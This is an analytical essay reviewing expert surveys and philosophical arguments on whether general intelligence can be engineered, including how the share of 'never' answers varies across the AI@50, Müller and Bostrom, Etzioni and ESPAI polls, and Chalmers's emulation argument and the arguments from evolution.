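# Can general intelligence be engineered? What experts answer, and how to weight specialists against a wider pool

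## The question, and the people who are asked it

Artificial intelligence began as a research field with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, written by McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues and dated 31 August 1955. They wanted ten people to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College, working out how machines might use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They based the study on a conjecture, offered without proof, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it".

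Anyone who calls general intelligence a solvable engineering problem accepts a version of that conjecture. The engineer's version is looser because nobody has to write the description down. A neural network trained on data holds its description in billions of numbers that no person chose, and if the network performs the task, it hardly matters whether it simulates any human thought process. The engineer's version is also stricter because a description that is possible in principle is not enough. People have to find it, or a procedure that finds it, with the time, data and computing power they can actually get. McCarthy and colleagues already thought that the main obstacle was writing the programs, more than the speed or memory of the computers of 1955.

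Since 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, researchers have repeatedly asked experts when machines will reach human intelligence, and sometimes whether they ever will. The share answering "never" has ranged from about 1% to 41%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how respondents understood the question and in who they were.

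### What "never" can mean

A person who says that machines will never match human intelligence may have any of four claims in mind:

1. It is impossible in principle.
2. It is possible, but beyond human researchers.
3. Present methods will not get there.
4. It will not happen soon.

Anyone who thinks general intelligence is impossible to engineer, even in principle, must also expect that nobody will do it soon or with present methods. But a person can hold either of those expectations and still think it is possible in principle. It is easy to mistake a doubt about today's methods for a doubt about the whole project.

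Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, which is close to a pure case of "impossible in principle". They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour depends on context and never settles into a fixed space of possible states, so past behaviour is not a representative sample of future behaviour. Statistical learning offers guarantees only when the training data and the later cases come from the same distribution. On their account, human behaviour never meets that condition, and faster hardware would not help. Yet Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and they do not claim that a computer would be unable to calculate a brain's dynamics if given the equations and the starting state. They argue that nobody can obtain these for a system of roughly 10^26 interacting particles.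 Their "impossible" therefore depends on what people can model and measure, which puts their position close to "beyond human researchers".

That other position has clearer defenders. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that cognition is a form of computation, so some algorithm for it exists. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and every learning method that anyone has invented or will invent. Her task is to find an algorithm that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They offer a proof that this task is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method for it whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They describe the result as "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

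*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) raises a serious objection to the proof. Guerzhoy points out that the proof lets the data come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behaviour has a great deal of structure (people who play chess make legal moves, for example). The same reasoning would "prove" that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and machines have learned to do that. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. If he is right, van Rooij and colleagues have not proved their position, though they can still hold it as an opinion.

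Doubt about present methods is much milder. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes a report on the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun, who thought that neither self-supervised learning (training a system to predict missing parts of its own data) nor lessons from neurobiology would be enough for AGI. But LeCun was also objecting to the word "general", and was content to speak of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. A survey by Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is a better example. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 respondents which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and 32.5% ticked methods "currently completely unknown". Respondents could tick more than one box, so some of these people may also have expected known methods to contribute. There was a separate box for answering that no method would ever contribute, and Müller and Bostrom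 found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they predicted. Respondents could evidently expect to need a new idea without expecting a long wait or thinking that human-level AI would never arrive.

An example of "not soon" comes from AI@50, the 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, which is nearly the wording of the 1955 conjecture. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" when they could have chosen "never", so they accepted that machines would eventually do everything the conjecture described.

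The answer to whether general intelligence can be engineered is "no" only if it is impossible in principle or beyond human researchers. When a respondent ticks "never", the surveyor can't tell which of the two they meant, and some respondents may have meant neither.

### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one system to do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can do. A chess program can only play chess, but a human player, in an example from van Rooij and colleagues, can also work out why an opponent has left the room angrily and later draw on the episode when writing a novel.

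Beyond this rough idea, definitions differ. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares several published ones. Under one, human-level AI implies that machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do; another requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *Human ≠ AGI* goes much further and requires a system that can also learn what no human can, which means humans themselves lack general intelligence. A respondent using that definition could answer "never" while expecting machines to equal people at everything people do.

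Surveyors have tried to get round this with their own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it has been defined in two ways. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. One expert still replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should have specified what "most" meant.

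The other version comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds. In this version, HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

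These definitions differ greatly. A machine that could do two thirds of all professions to an ordinary standard, but at great expense, would arguably meet Müller and Bostrom's definition and fall well short of the ESPAI one. So if people asked the ESPAI question give later dates or answer "never" more often, they are not necessarily more pessimistic.

Much smaller changes of wording can matter too. ESPAI also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the date for full automation should be close to the date for HLMI. In the 2023 survey, however, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. One difference between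 the questions is that respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before the question on full automation.

The definition also determines what an impossibility argument rules out. Even if nobody can ever model a whole human brain, a machine might still do the work of most professions adequately, as aircraft fly without modelling a bird. Landgrebe and Smith would disagree, because they hold that dialogue and adaptation to new situations depend on the entire system. But that is a further claim, and one can accept their view of brains without it.

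### Whom the surveyors ask

Researchers have surveyed several kinds of people on this question because nobody is an expert on it the way a structural engineer is an expert on bridges.

AGI researchers openly aim to build general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reached them through two Oxford conferences in December 2012 and described them as committed to the view that the field should return to that aim. These researchers know which designs people have tried, and they have probably thought about the question for years. They have also staked much of their careers on the answer being yes.

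AI researchers are a far larger group, who publish technical work on anything from translation to robot control. The 2023 ESPAI surveyed 2,778 of them who had published at six leading venues. They know first-hand what present methods do and where they fail, so their opinion should carry the most weight on the claim that present methods will not produce general intelligence. They have less basis for judging the long run. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines might become smarter than people, and Grace and colleagues call their respondents experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

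Philosophers and cognitive scientists know the arguments about what intelligence is and whether computation could suffice for it, and some know how much of human thinking remains unexplained. This knowledge helps them judge whether general intelligence is "impossible in principle" to engineer, but hardly helps them predict when it might arrive. Müller and Bostrom found many of the philosophers and cognitive scientists in their sample through a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, whose participants were mostly not technical and often critical of large claims for easy progress. The sample included 20 philosophers and 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists, compared with 107 computer scientists.

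Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, whatever the subject. They know how often confident predictions fail and how to express their uncertainty as a probability. Most of their record is on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is hard to say how well their skill applies to a question that may take decades to settle.

Members of the public know their own jobs, which is useful when a definition depends on human work, but their answers to unfamiliar questions can vary greatly with the wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the surveyors asked.

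Who counts as a specialist depends on the comparison. Any AI researcher is a specialist compared with the public, but people who attend AGI conferences are closer to the question than other AI researchers. A philosopher may be better qualified than either group to judge whether computation could ever be enough for general intelligence.

### How to read a survey figure

Respondents answer the standard question on dates with three years, which show roughly how their confidence grows over time. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, then asked by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI exists. For each probability, respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".

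In this format, "never" means the respondent expects the probability of HLMI never to reach the stated level. Someone who answers 2045 for 50% and "never" for 90% thinks HLMI is at least as likely as not, but expects the probability to stay below 90%. Someone who answers "never" for 10% denies, or very nearly denies, that HLMI will ever arrive, because they put its chance below 10% at every future date.

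Surveyors can also fix the years and ask for the probabilities. The two versions got different answers in the 2023 ESPAI, though they sound like the same question. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

The usual summary of such answers is the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. If five replies are 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040, but the mean, or average, is 2133 because one reply is so late. Late replies have the same effect in Müller and Bostrom's figures for the 50% question, where the median is 2040 and the mean is 2081.

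A reply of "never" can't be included in a mean, but it can be included in a median as an answer later than every date. Adding two "never" replies to the five above moves the median from 2040 to 2060. Müller and Bostrom left such replies out of their averages. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, the combined forecast cannot include a lasting chance of "never", even if some respondents believed there was one.

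Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31%. The 2023 ESPAI's rate was 15%. A low rate doesn't skew the results if the people who didn't reply hold similar views to those who did, but the rate alone can't show whether they do.

A researcher's belief passes through several stages before it becomes part of a published figure. First, the researcher has to enter the field, and people who think the goal absurd may well choose other work. Then the researcher has to be invited. Müller and Bostrom invited participants in conferences they had organised or hosted, members of a Greek professional association, and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Those invited then have to answer, and the surveyors pool the replies by median, mean or fitted curve, either including or excluding answers of "never". Finally, the replies are weighted, even if nobody sets out to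 do it. In Müller and Bostrom's sample, the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and the most-cited authors 29, so if every reply counts equally, the AGI group carries 42% of the weight and the most-cited authors 17%.

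## How many researchers answer "never"

Donald Michie's 1972 poll, the oldest in the record, gives no count of "never". Michie asked computer scientists how many years would pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reproduce five points from the graph he published in 1973. None of the respondents said 5 years, 1% said 10, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. These shares add up to only 62%. The other 38%, about 25 people, may have thought it would never happen, skipped the question or declined to guess, so the "never" share could have been anything from zero to 38%.

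### Polls that offered "never" as a choice

The organisers of AI@50, held from 13 to 15 July 2006, did offer "never" as an option. One aim of the conference was to project where AI was going or should be going (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). During the conference, participants answered 39 multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the results from the organisers and published three of them.

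The 41% comes from the question on when, at the earliest, machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 6 said within 10 years, 3 said 11 to 25 years, 14 said 26 to 50 years, 50 said "more than 50 years", and 50 said "never".

Two more questions from the same day were about the human brain. The organisers asked when people would understand its basic operations, or mental steps, well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 19 of 89 voters (21%) answered "never". When they asked the same about the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, 15 of 110 voters (14%) answered "never".

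Ten years later Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled a more senior group. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, a large association of AI researchers, sent his single question to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. Etzioni asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

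Etzioni presented these answers as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat, because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked anyone about threats. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years", although he was worried about the threat. They added that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

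That headline would also have been too strong. A Fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely, and probably a century off, would have ticked "more than 25 years" without thinking it inevitable. In his published response, Etzioni said that he and his critics differed on many details, but he did not dispute the 75%. They disagreed about how to interpret the answers of the 54 people who expected a long wait, and neither side said much about the 20 who answered "never".

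If the Fellows were consistent, those 20 answers imply that at most 25% of those who replied would have answered "never" about HLMI, and the true share may have been far lower. A machine that beat the best human minds in practically every field could surely carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Anyone who thinks HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense will never arrive should therefore say the same about superintelligence, though a person can easily doubt superintelligence and still expect HLMI.

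Müller and Bostrom found signs of this extra doubt. They asked respondents to suppose that HLMI already existed and estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years. The median answer from the most-cited authors, the group most like Etzioni's Fellows, was only 50%.

### "Never" at a probability mark

In their own survey Müller and Bostrom put a "never" box beside each of the three probabilities. Of 170 respondents, 2 ticked it at 10% (1.2%), 7 at 50% (4.1%) and 28 at 90% (16.5%). A consistent person who ticks "never" at 10% must also tick it at 50% and 90%, so the groups sit inside one another. That gives a rough picture of how likely each respondent thought it was that HLMI would ever arrive:

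- 2 people put the chance below 10%.
- 5 put it between 10% and 50%.
- 21 put it between 50% and 90%.
- 142 expected it to reach at least 90% at some date.

The 4.1% is therefore the share who thought it more likely than not that HLMI would never come, which is the closest match to what most people mean by "never". Of the 28 people who make up the 16.5%, 21 thought HLMI at least as likely as not, so it would be wrong to report from that figure that one expert in six thinks human-level AI will never exist.

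Respondents were supposed to assume no major disruption to science, such as a world war that ended AI research for good. Their "never" answers should therefore reflect doubts about the technology alone.

Another answer in the same survey is hard to reconcile with these. On the earlier question about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this means HLMI is unachievable, so all 30 should have ticked "never" at the 10% mark. Only 2 respondents did, so at least 28 of the 30 did not tick "never" at that mark, and at least 23 did not at the 50% mark.

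Perhaps some of them meant that no *single* method would be enough, or that the listed methods were the wrong way to think about the problem. Others may have wanted to express general scepticism, and then answered the question on dates more moderately. The number is close to the 28 who ticked "never" at 90%, so the 30 could be mostly the same people. Müller and Bostrom found no correlation between approaches and dates, but that does not rule out an overlap, because a comparison of average dates could have missed the "never" answers. They put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could check.

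For now, the 4.1% deserves more trust than the 17.8%. Respondents who gave dates had to give three answers about a defined milestone, while "no method" was one of seventeen boxes under a question about something else.

### Why 41% in one poll and 4% in another

| Poll | Milestone | How respondents could answer "never" | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Intelligence at adult human level | No count published | Unknown, at most 38% |
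| AI@50, 2006 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | One of five options | 41% (50 of 123) |
| AI@50, 2006 | Understanding the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | One of six options | 21% (19 of 89) |
| AI@50, 2006 | Understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | One of five options | 14% (15 of 110) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | HLMI (most professions, as well as a typical human) | A box at each probability | 1.2% at 10%, 4.1% at 50%, 16.5% at 90% |
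| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence | One of four options | 25% (20 of 80) |

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 41% and 4.1%. It is about nine points either way for AI@50 and at most about four for Müller and Bostrom's survey, so the two ranges are far apart. The polls also differed in answer format, milestone, audience and year, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

Making people pick a single answer can inflate the number who say "never". AI@50 voters had to choose one of five options, while Müller and Bostrom's respondents could spread their probability over different years. A voter who picks the likeliest of five options might choose "never" while giving it a probability of only a little over 20%, if each of the other four seemed less likely.

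The format could explain only about 12 points of the nearly 37-point gap, though. Anyone who puts "never" above 20% gives HLMI less than an 80% chance of ever arriving, and so would have ticked "never" at Müller and Bostrom's 90% mark. Only 28 of the 170 respondents ticked it. If the respondents had faced a five-way choice on the same milestone and answered in line with their probabilities, at most 16.5% would have picked "never".

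At the AI@50 conference, the share of "never" answers varied with the milestone. It was 41% for the question on "every aspect of human intelligence" and 14% for the one on the brain's architecture. Attendees answered both on the same day and chose from the same five options.

Thirteen fewer people voted on the architecture question, and the sceptics may have been the ones who stopped voting. But suppose that the 110 voters on architecture were all among the 123 who had voted on intelligence, and that all 13 who dropped out had earlier said "never". Another 15 could have answered "never" both times. That still leaves at least 22 of the original 50 who thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, yet expected people to learn enough about the brain's architecture to simulate human thought. (The question on the brain's basic operations can't carry the same argument,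 because 34 fewer people voted on it.)

The word "every" probably accounts for many of the "never" answers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a suggestion by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that voters may have read the question as partly about machine consciousness. Someone who believes that no machine will ever feel anything could then answer "never" while expecting machines to do any job. Müller and Bostrom's definition rules out this reading because it refers only to how well a machine carries out professions.

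Of the 73 voters who gave a date, 50 expected the milestone to take more than half a century. This also suggests that the milestone was demanding. If the format had only led more people to choose "never", the other voters would not have been so cautious.

The Dartmouth audience was mixed. Müller and Bostrom say it included many prominent AI researchers, every living participant of the 1956 project, graduate students funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians. According to the conference programme (Dartmouth College, 2006), the organisers had also invited twenty-five young postdocs. Muehlhauser thought many of the voters were probably college students. Nobody has published the votes by seniority, so we can't test whether the students were the sceptics. But a large share of a group can answer "never" even without students in it, as a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows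 did about superintelligence.

It is easier to check whether Müller and Bostrom's sample was too favorable to AGI. AGI researchers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and few of them are likely to have ticked "never". If none did, the 7 respondents who ticked it at the 50% mark would be 7.1% of the other 98, and the 28 who ticked it at the 90% mark would be 28.6%. Even the higher figure, which makes the most generous allowance for the forced choice, is well below 41%.

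The respondents outside the AGI group may not have been typical. More than two thirds of the people Müller and Bostrom invited did not answer, and a follow-up with non-respondents brought in only three more replies.

Opinion may have shifted between 2006 and 2012, but nobody put the AI@50 question to a comparable audience again. Müller and Bostrom report two small polls from the years between. In 2009, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave 2040 as the date for an even chance that a machine passes the Turing test, and in 2011, 35 participants in another conference gave 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. These dates resemble the ones from 2012–13, but both groups were interested enough to attend such conferences, so we can't use the existing polls to separate any effect of the year from that of the audience.

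Of the four explanations, the milestone has the best evidence. The format also contributes, by up to about 12 points. We can only guess how much depends on who was asked and when. Anyone who cites the 41% as the share of researchers who think AGI is impossible is relying on a question that was not about AGI as later surveys define it.

### The ESPAI record

The largest surveys are the hardest to use for counting "never". Respondents to ESPAI type numbers into text fields, so a person who thinks the milestone will never come has to enter a very low probability or a very large number of years. The published dates hide such answers because they are based on gamma curves, which always approach a probability of 100%. Those dates, which now cover four rounds of the survey, have still become the usual evidence for what AI researchers believe.

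| Survey round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI (all tasks) | Even chance of full automation (all occupations) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives the fourth round's dates and describes its sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

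They also warned that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when the results came out, and they predate every system released in 2025 and 2026.

The expected wait for HLMI has fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. The forecast date for full automation has moved much more. It shifted 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single round. The gap between the two dates has narrowed since 2022 but remains more than half a century, and Portfolio reports that the surveyors still cannot explain it.

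Two possible explanations for the 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations are relatively weak. One is that the two groups of respondents differed in outlook, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so they cannot have differed much. The other is that only the question on tasks included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science. This could explain the gap only if many of those asked about occupations expected a disaster or a lasting halt and allowed for it unprompted, which seems unlikely.

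The particular jobs that respondents considered beforehand seem a better explanation. One was a job they chose themselves as likely to be among the last automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they estimated when every occupation would be automated. People may also picture a "task" as something short and well specified, and an "occupation" as including responsibility, judgement and physical skill. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

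Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that writers quote the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise gives 2047 as the researchers' estimate, with a warning that other framings produce substantially different results. Respondents whose questions fixed the years gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, and everything later in their curves is extrapolation. It would therefore be a stretch to read the 2116 date for occupations as "perhaps never", though someone who saw only that date might reasonably do so.

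The raw answers are more useful here than the combined dates. Adamczewski reports that in the half of the 2023 survey that gave respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median respondent expected an even chance of full automation in 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. A mean that large must come from a few enormous entries, and it is hard to see what they could mean except "never". If about 390 people answered this version of the question (half of the 774 asked about full automation), three answers of 100 million years would be enough to produce a mean about that large.

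At the 10% mark for full automation, the mean was 508,000 years, so at least one or two people wanted to deny even a small chance. For HLMI, by contrast, the mean was 41 years at the 10% mark, 1,310 at 50% and 457,000 at 90%. Absurdly large numbers are prominent only at 90%, which is also where most of the "never" answers fell in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The means don't show how many people meant "never", because one answer of a billion raises the mean as much as ten answers of 100 million, and someone who typed 5,000 may also have meant "never". The percentiles do set an upper limit. At the 50% mark, 85% of respondents put HLMI no more than 50 years away and full automation no more than 200 years away. So at most about 15% can have meant "never" on either question, and for HLMI that 15% also includes anyone who expected a wait of 60 or 100 years. This limit is consistent with a figure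 near Müller and Bostrom's 4% but rules out one of 41%.

Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities sounded more doubtful. The median respondent put the chance of full automation within 50 years at 10%, and at least 15% of respondents put it at zero. A zero for the next 50 years is close to the "more than 50 years" that many people chose at AI@50, and is a weaker claim than "never".

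### Doubts about scaling

In 2025 a panel of the AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled, published a report with a survey of AI researchers. About three quarters of them doubted that scaling up present approaches, by building larger versions of existing systems with more data and computing power, would yield AGI. This share is much larger than any "never" count, but the researchers were asked a different question. A researcher may think that scaling will fail and still expect a new idea to succeed, so the three quarters belong with the people who say that present methods will not produce AGI.

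In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 3.9% said that nobody could build it.

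That is 54 people who said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and 4 who thought it impossible, so at least 50 of the 54 did not think it impossible. Twenty-three respondents thought that AGI already existed and another 45 expected it within five years, which makes 68 out of 103. At least 19 people must therefore have said both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it is here or at most five years away.

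The 3.9% is close to Müller and Bostrom's 4.1%, even though Cybernews offered a plain choice of answers, as the organisers of AI@50 had. This is some further reason to doubt that the forced choice produced the 41%. It is weak evidence, because 4 people out of 103 is compatible with a true share from about 1.5% to nearly 10%, and because AI progressed for twenty years between the AI@50 and Cybernews polls.

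## Why most researchers think general intelligence can be built, and why some do not

The surveys collected dates and probabilities from thousands of researchers but almost no reasons, so nobody knows how many of those who expect HLMI rely on any particular argument. Many may be extrapolating from the progress they have seen at work. Philosophers have written out the case for expecting HLMI, and they start from the fact that general intelligence already exists in people, which hardly anyone disputes.

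### The brain as a working example

If people are physical systems, then some physical systems are generally intelligent, so the laws of nature allow them. Whether anyone can build another one is a further question. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, answers it with what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
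3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something prevents people from using their abilities.

The terms are weaker than they sound. A "machine" is any complex system, such as a heart, whose parts behave and interact according to laws. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce human behavior. Chalmers also makes exceptions for disasters, loss of interest and deliberate prevention, so a nuclear war that ended computing would not prove him wrong.

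The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers argues that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that simulating a machine's smallest parts is one way to emulate the machine. That supports the view that emulation is possible in principle, but simulating a brain particle by particle would take far too much computing power. In practice an emulator would have to work at a coarser level below which the details stop mattering, perhaps that of neurons and their connections. Here Chalmers relies on the fact that people understand and simulate biological machines better each decade, and he sees no sign of a limit. Still, he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

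The premise also doesn't require an emulated brain to keep matching the brain it was copied from. The emulation might soon differ from the original and still talk, plan and solve problems as a person would. Similarly, a good weather model can go on producing realistic weather for as long as it runs, even though forecasters can't calculate next month's weather because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly.

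The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block reject the third premise. They think a system could behave exactly as a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees, but he points out that the argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute if intelligence is measured purely by what a system does. The surveyors also define HLMI purely by what a system does, so a researcher can agree with Searle completely and still estimate when it will arrive.

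Someone could still reject the first premise by holding that the mind is partly non-physical, that the non-physical part influences the brain, and that no machine could reproduce its influence. If that were true, general intelligence might be impossible to engineer even in principle. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for one this strong. He adds that people know too little about the brain and consciousness to call the matter entirely settled.

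Anyone who accepts that the brain is physical has good reason to think general intelligence can be built in principle, but much less reason to think human researchers can build it, because something can exist and still be too hard for people to make.

### What evolution adds

The evolutionary argument concerns how difficult general intelligence is to build. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, by keeping whatever variations survived. Engineers can plan, test an idea in an afternoon and borrow from one another, so they should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, because birds, bats and insects were evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aircraft.

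Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments from evolution. The first is that building general intelligence can't be extremely hard if evolution, a blind process, produced it. They point out that this works only if engineers are good at finding solutions by other means, which requires separate evidence. The second is that people could rerun evolution on a computer. This is a claim about computing power, and they estimated how much it would take.

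Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at roughly 10^25. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations per second, so simulating all of them in real time would take 10^28 per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a billion times more, or 10^37 per second. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time could do 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that pace the 21 tenfold increases from 10^16 to 10^37 would take about 140 years.

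An engineer rerunning evolution to produce intelligence could skip much of the computation, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the argument from rerunning evolution could succeed.

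They also raised an objection that applies to both arguments. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence appeared on most planets with life. People could not have found themselves on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may be no evidence of how hard it is to evolve.

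Whether they can learn anything from it depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss in which God creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, and you are one of the people created. The self-indication assumption is that you should favour theories on which more observers exist, so before you learn anything else, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Used alone, it leaves heads and tails equally likely.

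If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us. The self-indication assumption favors hypotheses on which more such observers exist, so it makes easy evolution overwhelmingly probable, almost regardless of what biologists discover. Some people will take that as a reason to distrust the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans is not evidence either way, and we have to look at the rest of the evolutionary record.

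The evolution of other animals offers some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. Our existence didn't depend on any of this happening outside the human line, so these abilities are probably not very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system. However, nervous systems themselves evolved only once, and no other animal has reached a human level of intelligence. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could never have extended that far.

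The timing of human evolution also suggests that it did not depend on dozens of separate flukes. Suppose intelligence required several improbable steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the few planets that complete them all, the share that finish within a given fraction of the habitable period is that fraction raised to the power of the number of steps. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With seven steps, 21% (0.8^7) of successful planets would have finished this early, compared with about 1% with twenty steps. The model also implies that probably no more than one of the hard steps occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

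The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, it would be odd for it to have appeared so late in Earth's habitable period. He thought it more likely that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved on Earth by luck. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the late timing counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. Overall, they judge the evidence under the self-sampling assumption to be mixed, perhaps giving moderate support to the evolutionary argument.

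Even if Carter was right that evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, that luck matters only to someone who has to repeat the search. Engineers can see from the human brain that intelligence is possible, and they can copy parts of it. The objection weakens the claim that intelligence is easy to find, but it doesn't affect the emulation argument.

### Skill that nobody can write down

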